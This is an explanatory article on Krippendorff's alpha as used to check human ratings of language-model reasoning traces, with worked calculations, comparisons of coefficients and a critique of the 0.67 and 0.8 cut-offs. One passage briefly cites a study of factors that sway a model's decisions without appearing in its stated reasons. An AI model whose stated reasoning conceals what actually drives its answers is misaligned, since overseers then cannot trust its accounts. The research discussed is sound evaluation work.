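# Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of language-model reasoning: what a value near 0.7 does and does not establish

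## Rating the reasoning of language models, and what agreement is meant to show

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely people agree when they independently rate the same items. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced it in 1970. It comes from content analysis, in which trained readers classify or score newspaper articles, broadcasts and speeches. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the ratings are statistically unrelated to the items, as if everyone had scored them without looking.

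Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have adopted Krippendorff's alpha to check human ratings of the quality of a model's reasoning, among other uses. Several recent papers report an alpha near 0.7 as a sign that their ratings are sound.

### Reasoning traces, and why people read them

Many language models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. For example, a model asked to make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7 might write that 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24.

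The easiest way to test such a model is to compare its final answer with an answer key. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call this generally insufficient, because a correct answer does not imply that the steps before it were correct. For example, a trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes would get full marks, even though the method is invalid. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* points out that a correct answer can also hide unnecessary steps. Scores for traces also matter because developers use them to pick the most promising of several attempts at a problem, and as rewards in training. If an irrelevant feature such as length raises the scores, training will produce more of it.

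To rate a language model's reasoning, researchers sample reasoning traces from one or more datasets and give each trace to several annotators. The annotators work separately and score each trace on a few qualities, commonly from 1 to 5. The scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. The researchers then compute alpha from the scores.

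*Thinking Inertia* (2026), a recent example of this design, tests whether models go on reasoning after being told not to. Five annotators independently scored the same 402 texts for relevance on a five-point scale, with an ordinal alpha of 0.919. Other studies vary the design. In *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), three experts wrote the guidelines together, independently judged the reasoning for 732 coding tasks from four datasets, and then settled their differences by discussion. They marked the reasoning as incorrect in 376 cases, just over half.

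### Coherence, accuracy and completeness

Three qualities recur in these studies under varying names. A trace is coherent if each step builds on something the trace has already established. It is accurate if its facts are true and its inferences sound. It is complete if it contains every step or consideration the answer needs.

These are working definitions, and the field has no standard ones. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a proliferation of datasets and scoring methods without any consensus on what to evaluate. They propose four criteria of their own:

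- factuality, meaning that reliable sources or the question itself support the information in a step
- validity, meaning that a step contains no logical error
- coherence, meaning that earlier steps supply whatever a step presupposes
- utility, meaning that a step helps to reach the correct answer

"Accuracy" on a rating form covers both of the first two criteria. Completeness is not a separate criterion among the four. Coherence is, but in a narrow sense. A trace is incoherent if it includes the step "next, we add 42 to 16" without having explained where the 42 came from, even if 42 is the right number. Lee and Hockenmaier also call coherence inherently more subjective than the other criteria. They give the example of a step in a science question set stating that a part of something is present in that thing, which one research team labelled necessary and another unnecessary.

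*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scheme, with twelve attributes. These include completeness (whether the text explains all the necessary steps and evidence), correctness (whether all the steps and answers are objectively correct) and plausibility (whether the text sounds right, regardless of truth). Three of the authors did the human scoring themselves and reported no agreement statistic, but they suggest that a larger study should report one.

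*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) adapts Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria. It replaces validity with faithfulness, defines coherence as the logical flow between steps, and moves correct calculation, which the survey places under validity, to utility. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) comes closest to the three qualities above, since its two annotators scored model-written justifications for correctness, coherence and completeness on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Their alphas for the justifications and the supporting evidence ranged from −0.043 to 0.419, well below 0.7.

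In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated coherence from 0 to 100. The first of the three criteria on their form was whether the reasoning kept to a consistent ethical framework. Yet traces that stayed within one framework averaged 81.2, and the two groups that moved between frameworks averaged 81.3 and 81.2. A language model that also rated coherence gave the same three groups 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4, on the 36 items where the comparison was possible. The human ratings do not seem to reflect the first criterion.

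The alphas these papers report for "coherence" therefore measure agreement on different questions. Before comparing them, a reader has to look up what raters were asked in each paper.

### The AgentAuditor study

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe such a study in unusual detail in *AgentAuditor*. The paper presents a method for getting a language model to judge whether an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email or a file system, behaved safely. The method stores past cases with worked reasoning, retrieves those most similar to a new case, and has the model reason from them. The researchers wanted to know whether the resulting reasoning traces were better than the risk analyses that the same models write without the method.

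They drew 100 cases at random from their own benchmark, 50 about safety and 50 about security. Two models analysed every case, once with AgentAuditor and once without, which produced 200 reasoning traces and 200 plain risk analyses. Six experts then rated all 400 texts independently, after standardised training and ten reference examples. One passage of the appendix gives the number of experts as five, but the reported 2,400 sets of ratings match six. Each set held three scores from 1 to 5, making 7,200 scores in total.

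| Quality | What the annotator rates | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 3 | Meaning of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | How logical and easy to follow the sequence of steps is | Very confusing | Neutral or average | Very logical |
| Reasoning soundness | How reasonable or valid the steps appear | Very unreasonable or flawed | Neutral or average | Very reasonable or valid |
| Completeness | How far the text appears to cover the relevant safety and security points | Misses many key points | Covers the main key points | Covers all explicit key points |

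Logical structure roughly means coherence, but it also includes some readability. Reasoning soundness covers the part of accuracy that concerns inference, and the form has no separate question about facts. The scales are also less alike than they look, because a 3 is neutral on the first two and mildly positive on the third. Two of the three questions are about how the reasoning appears to the annotator.

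Luo and colleagues averaged the six scores for each text on each quality and compared the systems on those averages. The AgentAuditor traces scored highest on all three qualities. To show that the scores were reliable, they computed the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. They describe computing one alpha for each quality but report only a single value, 0.86, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts agreed as well about completeness as about logical structure. Citing the usual cut-offs, above 0.67 for acceptable and above 0.8 for good, they conclude that 0.86 "corroborates the reliability of our evaluation".

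That is a high value for this kind of work. Others land lower and draw much the same conclusion:

- *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in conversation, had people rate 60 conversations from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.687 for coherence and 0.657 for helpfulness, and the paper calls both acceptable for subjective scales of this type.
- *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compared human grades for 117 agent traces with a language model's grades. Across the qualities it graded, alpha averaged 0.73 on one part of the data and 0.67 on the other.
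- *Beyond Description* (2025) made a similar comparison between six experts and a model that scored answers for correctness and detail. The alphas were 0.74 and 0.75, "thus confirming the reliability" of the automated scoring.

Only the *T1-Bench* figures measure agreement among people. In the other two papers, one of the raters is a language model, and agreement between a person and a model doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as agreement between two people.

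### Agreement, reliability and validity

People use these three words interchangeably in everyday speech. The bathroom scale example in Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* helps to distinguish them.

If someone steps on a scale three times in a row and reads 150, 150 and 151 pounds, the readings agree. Agreement describes only the readings already taken. A claim of reliability also covers future readings, because a reliable scale would give about the same number if the person stepped on it again under similar conditions. Validity is the degree to which the scale measures what it is meant to measure. If the scale at the doctor's office shows that the one at home is five pounds off, the home scale is somewhat less valid, however steady its readings. It would be even less valid as a measure of height, because it measures weight, even though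 its readings would be just as consistent and would correlate with height.

Six annotators agree if they all give a reasoning trace a 4 for accuracy. Their ratings are reliable to the degree that six other annotators with the same instructions would also have given it a 4, and valid to the degree that the 4 reflects how accurate the trace is. Ratings with no reliability cannot be valid, because they don't measure anything well. But reliability is not enough for validity, since annotators can agree on a wrong score.

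Krippendorff divides reliability further, into stability, reproducibility and accuracy. Stability is one annotator's consistency over time: the same person rates the same traces again a month later, and the two sets of scores match. Reproducibility requires different people, working apart from the same instructions, to arrive at the same scores. Accuracy requires the scores to match a standard that is already known to be right. (This is accuracy as a property of the annotators' work. The accuracy that annotators rate is a property of the trace.)

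These studies use alpha to measure reproducibility. Without a second round of ratings from the same person or an answer key, it cannot show stability or accuracy. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that reproducibility is the most feasible of the three to test. Researchers with enough money can hire more annotators, but there may be no agreed standard for checking the accuracy of ratings of a quality like coherence.

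Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example is set up like a study of reasoning traces. Five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated, from 0 to 3, how strong each article made the challenger look. The ordinal alpha was 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff call "a modest degree of reliability". *Beyond Description* describes nearly the same value more favorably.

### From an alpha of 0.7 to a trusted finding

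Many papers suggest that their findings can be trusted because alpha was about 0.7. Few authors say this outright, but Luo and colleagues come close when they write that a high alpha "validates the use of the average scores" for comparing systems. They infer from agreement among annotators that the scores can show which system reasons better, and that inference requires several assumptions. Stated in full, the argument from an alpha near 0.7 has six premises, and the conclusion needs all of them.

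1. The coefficient fits the scale. Alpha depends on a rule for how far apart two ratings are, and the rule has to suit scores that are ordered but perhaps not evenly spaced. Practice differs here: Luo and colleagues used the ordinal rule for their five-point scales, and *T1-Bench* used the interval rule, which assumes equal steps.
2. A value of 0.7 is high enough. Some threshold divides usable ratings from unusable ones, and 0.7 is on the right side of it for the purpose at hand.
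3. The value reflects the annotators, and not merely the spread of the items. The same people, applying the same care to a set of traces that were more alike in quality or less alike, would have earned about the same alpha.
4. The value would recur with other annotators and other items. The people and the traces in the study stand in for a larger supply of both.
5. Ratings that agree are correct. When the annotators converge on a 4 for accuracy, the trace deserves a 4.
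6. The reliability of single ratings carries over to the study's results. Alpha describes one annotator's rating of one trace, while the published finding is usually something else, such as an average over annotators, a ranking of models, or the claim that an automated judge can replace the people.

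## How alpha is computed from ordinal ratings

Whether alpha fits a five-point quality scale depends on which version of it a study used. There are several, and they share one formula:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average squared difference between ratings that different annotators gave the same item. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the average squared difference between ratings paired at random from the whole set. When $D_o/D_e$ is 1, alpha is 0, and two ratings of the same trace are typically as far apart as two ratings picked at random. Alpha can also be negative, for example if one of two annotators misreads the form and gives the best traces a 1 and the worst a 5. At an alpha of 0.7, the average squared difference between ratings of the same item is 30% of what random pairing would produce.

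The versions differ only in the difference function, which is the rule for how far apart two ratings are.

### Krippendorff's example, step by step

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four annotators score 12 items from 1 to 5. Seven of the 48 ratings are missing. The items could be reasoning traces scored for coherence.

| Item | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Annotator D | Ratings with a partner |
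|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | – | 3 | – | – | 0 |

Item 12 has only one rating, so there is nothing to compare it with, and it drops out. The remaining 40 ratings are nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s.

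The next step is to count how often each pair of scores occurs on the same item. Item 2 received the scores 2, 2, 3 and 2. Pairing each rating with the other three gives 12 ordered pairs: six of 2 with 2, three of 2 with 3, and three of 3 with 2. Krippendorff divides these counts by 3, one less than the number of ratings, so item 2 adds 2, 1 and 1 to the totals, or 4 altogether. Item 11, which has two ratings, adds 2. The division makes every rating count once. Without it, an item with four ratings would weigh six times as much as an item with two.

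The totals form what Krippendorff calls a coincidence matrix:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Exact matches are on the diagonal and add up to 32 of the 40. The other 8 are disagreements, and the difference function determines how much each one counts.

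For ordinal ratings, the distance between two scores depends on how many ratings lie between them. Imagine all 40 ratings lined up from lowest to highest. The nine 1s fill places 1 to 9, so their midpoint is place 5. The thirteen 2s come next, and the ten 3s fill places 23 to 32, with their midpoint at 27.5. A 1 and a 3 are therefore 22.5 places apart. Adding half of the 1s, all of the 2s and half of the 3s gives the same number, which the formula then squares:

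$$\delta_{13}^2 = \left(\frac{9}{2} + 13 + \frac{10}{2}\right)^2 = 22.5^2 = 506.25$$

In general, if $n_g$ is the number of times the annotators used score $g$, the squared distance between a lower score $c$ and a higher score $k$ is

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

The distances are computed from the ratings, so the same two scores can be close together in one study and far apart in another. Within a study, pairs of scores with the same numerical difference can also be different distances apart. Here a 1 and a 3 are 22.5 places apart, but a 3 and a 5 are only 11.5 apart, because the annotators seldom gave high scores. After squaring, the distance between 1 and 3 counts almost four times as much as the distance between 3 and 5.

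The observed disagreement is the sum of the off-diagonal counts, each multiplied by its squared distance, divided by the 40 ratings. Since the matrix is symmetrical, it is enough to add up one half and double it:

$$D_o = \frac{2}{40}\left(\frac{4}{3}\cdot 121 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 506.25 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 900 + \frac{4}{3}\cdot 132.25 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 361 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 56.25\right) = 47.275$$

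For the expected disagreement, the pairs come from the whole set. There are nine 1s and ten 3s, so there are 90 ways to pair a 1 with a 3. Multiplying the number of ways by the squared distance, for every pair of different scores, gives a sum of 199,740. Doubling this and dividing by 40 × 39 (each rating can pair with any of the 39 others) gives 256.08. So

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{47.275}{256.08} = 0.815$$

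Almost three quarters of the observed disagreement comes from item 6, on which the four annotators gave four different scores.

### Four alphas from the same ratings

Krippendorff computes alpha for these ratings with four difference functions. The nominal function treats scores as names, so any two different scores are equally far apart. The interval function squares the numerical difference between scores. The ratio function measures differences relative to the size of the scores, which suits quantities with a true zero, such as a count of errors.

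| Function | Squared difference | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 5 | Observed | Expected | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 if the scores differ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | Places apart in the line-up, squared | 121 | 506.25 | 16 | 47.275 | 256.08 | 0.815 |
| Interval | $(c-k)^2$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.433 | 2.872 | 0.849 |
| Ratio | $\left(\frac{c-k}{c+k}\right)^2$ | 0.111 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.797 |

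The units of the "observed" and "expected" disagreements differ from row to row, but they cancel because alpha divides one by the other.

The interval value is higher than the ordinal value mainly because of item 10. All three annotators who rated it gave it a 5, the highest and rarest score. Pairs that include a 5 account for 41% of the expected disagreement under the interval function, because a 5 is far from most other scores. They account for 28% under the ordinal function, because few ratings separate a 4 from a 5. Agreement on the 5s therefore raises alpha more under the interval function.

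Two of the four alphas are above 0.8, the usual cut-off for "good", and two are below it. If a report gives an alpha without naming the function, readers can't tell which case applies.

The gap can be much wider. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, which uses a scale from 0 to 3, alpha is 0.76 with the ordinal function, 0.757 with the interval function, 0.66 with the ratio function and 0.48 with the nominal function. The nominal value is so low because the annotators disagreed often, but usually only slightly. About 95% of the disagreements in the coincidence matrix are between neighbouring scores, and no article received both a 0 and a 3.

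Hayes and Krippendorff point out that ordinal alpha is always higher than nominal alpha if the disagreements follow the order of the scale, so comparing the two is a useful check. If ordinal alpha for coherence were no higher than nominal alpha, annotators who disagreed about a trace would be about as likely to be far apart as expected by chance. That would cast doubt on whether they were using the five points as an ordered scale.

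### "Ordinal" can mean two things

Software packages and papers define the "ordinal" function differently, so naming it does not always identify the calculation. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), which introduces an R package, lists the ordinal function as the plain squared difference between ranks. This treats adjacent ranks as equally far apart and is identical to the interval function. For Krippendorff's 12 items, it gives an alpha of 0.849, while Krippendorff's ordinal function gives 0.815.

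*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models judge text, describes ordinal distance both as a squared difference in rank and as a formula based on how often each rank occurs. It says the formula usually reduces to the squared difference, but this is true only if the annotators used the scale points about equally often.

Some recent papers specify how they calculate ordinal distance. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compares human and model ratings of recorded conversations, states that its distance uses the cumulative frequencies of the scores rather than the raw squared difference, and it names its software. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the full ordinal formula for its 0-to-10 scale. Either approach lets a reader with access to the ratings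 reproduce alpha.

### Several annotators and missing ratings

Studies of reasoning traces rarely have a complete table of ratings. Annotators drop out or skip items, and researchers who hire many people online often give each person only a small share of the traces. Alpha uses every item with at least two ratings, weighted by its number of ratings, so researchers don't have to fill in gaps or discard incomplete items. Hayes and Krippendorff's annotators produced 159 of the 200 possible ratings, and all 159 entered the calculation.

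The number of annotators doesn't matter, since the coincidence matrix records pairs of scores and not who gave them. Swapping annotator A's and annotator C's scores on item 6 would leave alpha unchanged. This suits a claim about reproducibility, in which the annotators are supposed to be interchangeable. But it also means that alpha doesn't show how careful each annotator was, so five careful annotators and one careless one may get the same alpha as six moderately careful ones.

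A researcher can find such cases by leaving out one annotator or one item at a time and recomputing alpha. Hughes does this with Krippendorff's ratings and finds that removing item 6 raises the nominal alpha from 0.743 to 0.857 and the ordinal alpha from 0.815 to 0.944. In a set this small, a single ambiguous trace can lower agreement from nearly perfect to good.

The formula also does not account for why a rating is missing. If annotators skip the traces they find hardest to judge, those traces have fewer ratings and count for less, and alpha will tend to be too high.

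### How alpha relates to other coefficients

Percent agreement, the simplest alternative to alpha, is the share of pairs of ratings that match exactly. It can differ widely from alpha, though an alpha of 0.7 is easily misread as 70% agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70, but given how often they used each label, they would have agreed on about 54 by chance. They therefore reached 16 of the 46 possible agreements beyond chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.35.

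Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and an older coefficient called Scott's pi all make this correction. With $A_o$ for observed agreement and $A_e$ for agreement expected by chance, each is

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Agreement coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, uses how often each annotator gives each rating. Scott's pi pools both annotators' ratings, and Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to larger groups. Nominal alpha also pools the ratings and approaches Fleiss's kappa as the number of ratings grows. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, equates nominal alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa, but it corresponds to Scott's pi.

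Hayes and Krippendorff consider Cohen's approach a mistake. Having one generous annotator and one strict one is a form of unreliability, yet it raises kappa for a given level of observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio are less worried, because annotators with different habits will usually agree less often. They think the choice should depend on whether the question is about these particular annotators or about arbitrary ones. That favours pooling when the claim is that other people would have given the same ratings. The practical difference is often tiny. In another of their examples, with 88% agreement, Cohen's kappa is 0.801 and Scott's pi is 0.800.

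These coefficients all treat a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 5, which is a serious drawback for quality scores. Weighted kappa solves this for two annotators by assigning a penalty to each pair of scores, most often the squared difference. With that penalty, it is very close to interval alpha.

The intraclass correlation comes from the analysis of variance. Hughes shows how interval alpha arises from a simple model in which each rating is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, and an error. If $\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance of the item effects and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors, then

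$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Under this model, an interval alpha of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between items, as the annotators see them, and 30% comes from everything else.

Some intraclass correlations ignore constant differences in strictness between annotators, as does Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order in which two annotators put the items. Hayes and Krippendorff note that ordinal alpha equals Spearman's correlation when two annotators rank items without ties. The two can be quite different when annotators score items on a shared scale.

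Suppose one annotator gives four traces the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same traces 2, 3, 4 and 5. They put the traces in the same order but never give any trace the same score.

| Coefficient | Annotators | Credit for near misses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two or more | No | 0 |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more | No | −0.28 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | −0.23 |
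| Nominal alpha | Two or more | No | −0.12 |
| Interval alpha | Two or more | Yes | 0.71 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences | Two | Yes | 0.71 |
| Ordinal alpha | Two or more | Yes | 0.73 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency version | Two or more | Yes | 1 |
| Spearman's correlation | Two | Compares order only | 1 |

Two people who disagree about every trace can therefore reach an ordinal alpha of 0.73. Even with many more than four traces following the same pattern, the value would settle at 0.69. Whether this disagreement is a problem depends on how the ratings are used. It would hardly affect a study that only compares traces to find the better one, but a study that counts traces rated at least 4 would get two from one annotator and one from the other.

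Real ratings show a similar but smaller spread. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) includes a case in which two observers rated a teacher on 35 items, using a four-point scale. The observers agreed on 77% of the items and differed by one step on the rest. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, weighted kappa was 0.68 or 0.77 depending on the weights, the intraclass correlation was 0.81, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.83. Across all the paper's data, however, the correlations almost always led to the same conclusion about reliability, and weighted kappa with squared differences often did too. The coefficients differ mainly in whether they count near misses as partial agreement.

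*Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.81 and an intraclass correlation of 0.84 for three annotators who rated search results on a six-point scale. The paper describes the intraclass correlation as a measure of absolute consistency, but the formula it gives is for the version that ignores differences in how strictly annotators rate. Alpha counts those differences as disagreement, so part of the gap between the two values may be due to one annotator rating more generously than the others.

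### Ordinal or interval for a score from 1 to 5

The ordinal function is usually the better default for ratings of coherence, accuracy or completeness on a five-point scale, because it does not require equal steps between points. The interval function requires equal steps and counts a two-point disagreement as exactly four times as serious as a one-point disagreement. Researchers seldom have evidence for either assumption. The steps are probably unequal if a 1 means that a trace is nonsense, a 2 means that it has serious flaws, and a 4 and a 5 differ only in polish.

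Replacing the numbers that stand for the ranks with other increasing numbers can change the interval alpha but not the ordinal alpha. If the top score in Krippendorff's example were called 10 instead of 5, with every annotator's judgment unchanged, the interval alpha would rise from 0.849 to 0.958, while the ordinal alpha would stay at 0.815. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), in which two people rated 451 items on three-point scales, gives this as a reason for using the ordinal function.

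The ordinal function also assumes, less obviously, that the distance between two scores is the number of ratings between them. Suppose that 100 ratings consist of two 1s, three 2s, five 3s, forty 4s and fifty 5s, which is not unusual when a good model writes the traces. A 4 and a 5 are then 45 places apart, while a 1 and a 3 are only 6.5 places apart. After squaring, confusing a 4 with a 5 counts about 48 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 3. This weighting makes sense for ranking the traces, because mixing up 4s and 5s scrambles the order of most of them, but it makes much less sense for finding the few traces with serious errors.

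In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) objects that ordinal weights have no straightforward interpretation when they depend on the sample. Gwet proposes fixed weights instead, under which scores one, two, three and four points apart on a five-point scale have distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6 : 10. With these weights, alpha for Krippendorff's 12 items is 0.834, between the ordinal and interval values. Fixed weights are easier to compare across studies, but these again assume that all one-point steps are equal. De Raadt and colleagues report that many statisticians consider the arbitrary choice of weights a weakness of weighted kappa, and the same criticism applies to the choice of a difference function for alpha.

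There is also an argument for the interval function. Researchers who average five-point scores already treat the steps between scores as equal, since an average is only meaningful if a 2 and a 4 amount to the same as two 3s. Interval alpha therefore matches their analysis more closely than ordinal alpha does.

The simplest solution is to report both values. They differ by only 0.002 for Hayes and Krippendorff's articles, so the choice makes no practical difference there. In Krippendorff's 12-item example they differ by 0.034, which can change a verdict. *T1-Bench* reported only interval alphas, 0.687 for coherence and 0.657 for helpfulness. A drop of 0.034 would put coherence below the common cut-off of 0.667, and a rise of 0.034 would put helpfulness above it.

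## The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8

Papers usually justify accepting an alpha near 0.7 by comparing it with two cut-offs, 0.667 (often rounded to 0.67) and 0.8. Both come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, *Content Analysis*. He regarded values above 0.8 as good, but warned that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions. An alpha of 0.7 is near the bottom of that lower range.

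### From a caution to a pass mark

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, brought Krippendorff's cut-offs into computational linguistics. At the time, researchers who labelled the structure of conversations reported agreement in different ways. One team gave the percentage of matching labels for pairs of annotators across thirteen categories. Another argued informally that a highly experienced group and a mixed group had agreed about equally well, and neither team allowed for chance. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure and reported that content analysts saw values above 0.8 as good reliability and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as "allowing tentative conclusions to be drawn".

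Krippendorff's rule was for alpha, but it came to be applied to kappa. Artstein and Poesio point out that the two are nearly equivalent for unordered labels but can differ greatly on a rating scale. The wording also changed, from "highly tentative and cautious" to "tentative". One early study that followed Carletta, *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* (1997), gives the lower limit as 0.68.

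Krippendorff became stricter. In the 2004 edition of the textbook he wrote that even 0.800 is "a pretty low standard", and Artstein and Poesio take this to mean that 0.8 is the minimum for any serious purpose. In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf compared several proposed standards and concluded that 0.90 would satisfy everyone and 0.80 would do in most situations, but that below 0.80 "there exists great disagreement".

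### The reason for 0.8

Krippendorff originally justified the 0.8 cut-off by observing that when researchers code two variables by hand with a reliability below 0.8, the correlations they find between those variables "tend to be insignificant". He was concerned that researchers would miss a real relationship because their data were too noisy.

Random errors weaken a correlation by a predictable amount. If $r$ is the true correlation between two variables, and $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the reliabilities of their ratings, the ratings will on average show a correlation of about

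$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{\alpha_x \alpha_y}$$

Charles Spearman published this formula in 1904. It applies to alpha under the simple model in which alpha is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items.

Suppose researchers rate traces for coherence and completeness, and the true correlation between the two is 0.5. An observed correlation has to reach about 0.36 with 30 traces, or about 0.20 with 100, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

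| Reliability of both ratings | Expected correlation | Significant with 30 traces | Significant with 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | No, but close | Yes |
| 0.667 | 0.33 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | No | Barely |

With 30 traces, an alpha of 0.8 is high enough for the correlation to be significant, but 0.7 is not. With 100, even 0.4 is just enough. The alpha needed also depends on the strength of the true correlation and on whether one or both variables are rated. If the researchers compare coherence ratings with something they know exactly, such as the length of each trace, an alpha of 0.7 reduces a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.42, which is significant with 30 traces. The argument is a good reason to want reliable ratings, but it doesn't justify a cut-off of 0.8 in particular.

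It also assumes that errors are random. If every annotator gives long traces too much credit for both coherence and completeness, the two sets of ratings will correlate even if the qualities do not. Because all the annotators make the same error, it doesn't lower alpha, and raising the cut-off to 0.9 would not detect it.

### What different papers call 0.7

The best-known scale in medicine is the one J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. They called agreement poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. A value of 0.7 is therefore "substantial" on their scale, although Krippendorff advises great caution at that level.

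Recent papers use both scales, and sometimes alter them. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, Attri, Attri and colleagues (2025) had three people rate model-written product summaries from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Alpha averaged 0.70 at first, and 0.86 after the raters discussed their larger disagreements. The paper describes 0.70 as moderate and 0.86 as substantial. Its bands have the same boundaries as Landis and Koch's, but each band's label is one step lower, so 0.70 would be "substantial" on their scale.

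*Beyond Description* makes the opposite mistake and overstates what the lower cut-off shows. It states that a value above 0.67 "indicates a high level of agreement and data reliability", and cites the 2018 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. In 1980, Krippendorff allowed only highly tentative conclusions above this cut-off.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, cite both conventions for one kappa value. They study factors that sway a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. To check their automated detector, two of them read 100 model responses and judged whether each cited a given factor as a reason. Cohen's kappa was 0.737. The paper calls this substantial, citing Landis and Koch, and adds that a kappa above 0.67 is "typically considered acceptable for drawing research conclusions", without the earlier qualifier "tentative".

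| Source | Coefficient | What 0.70 would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, 1977 | Kappa | Substantial |
| Krippendorff, 1980 | Alpha | Enough for highly tentative and cautious conclusions |
| Carletta | Kappa | Enough for tentative conclusions |
| Neuendorf, 2002 | Several | In the range where standards disagree |
| Attri and colleagues | Alpha | Moderate |
| *Beyond Description* | Alpha | High |
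| Arcuschin and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | Substantial, and acceptable for research conclusions |

James adds that medical and psychometric researchers often want an intraclass correlation above 0.75 before they call reliability strong. Interval alpha is closely related to that coefficient, so the same ratings could be called "substantial" when reported as alpha but fall short of "strong" when reported as an intraclass correlation.

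Arcuschin and colleagues' study also shows how little can separate a pass from a fail. Two of the models they tested as detectors, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, each matched the human consensus on 84 of the 100 responses, but GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.673 and GPT-4o's was 0.657. The researchers used GPT-5-mini in their main experiments and note that its kappa exceeds the 0.67 threshold, but one more mismatch would have put it below.

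### Why beating chance is not the test

Testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance avoids disputes over how to describe a value of alpha, but even weak agreement can be statistically significant. With two annotators and 400 traces, an interval alpha of 0.1 would be significant at the 5% level, even though about 90% of the variance in the ratings would be noise.

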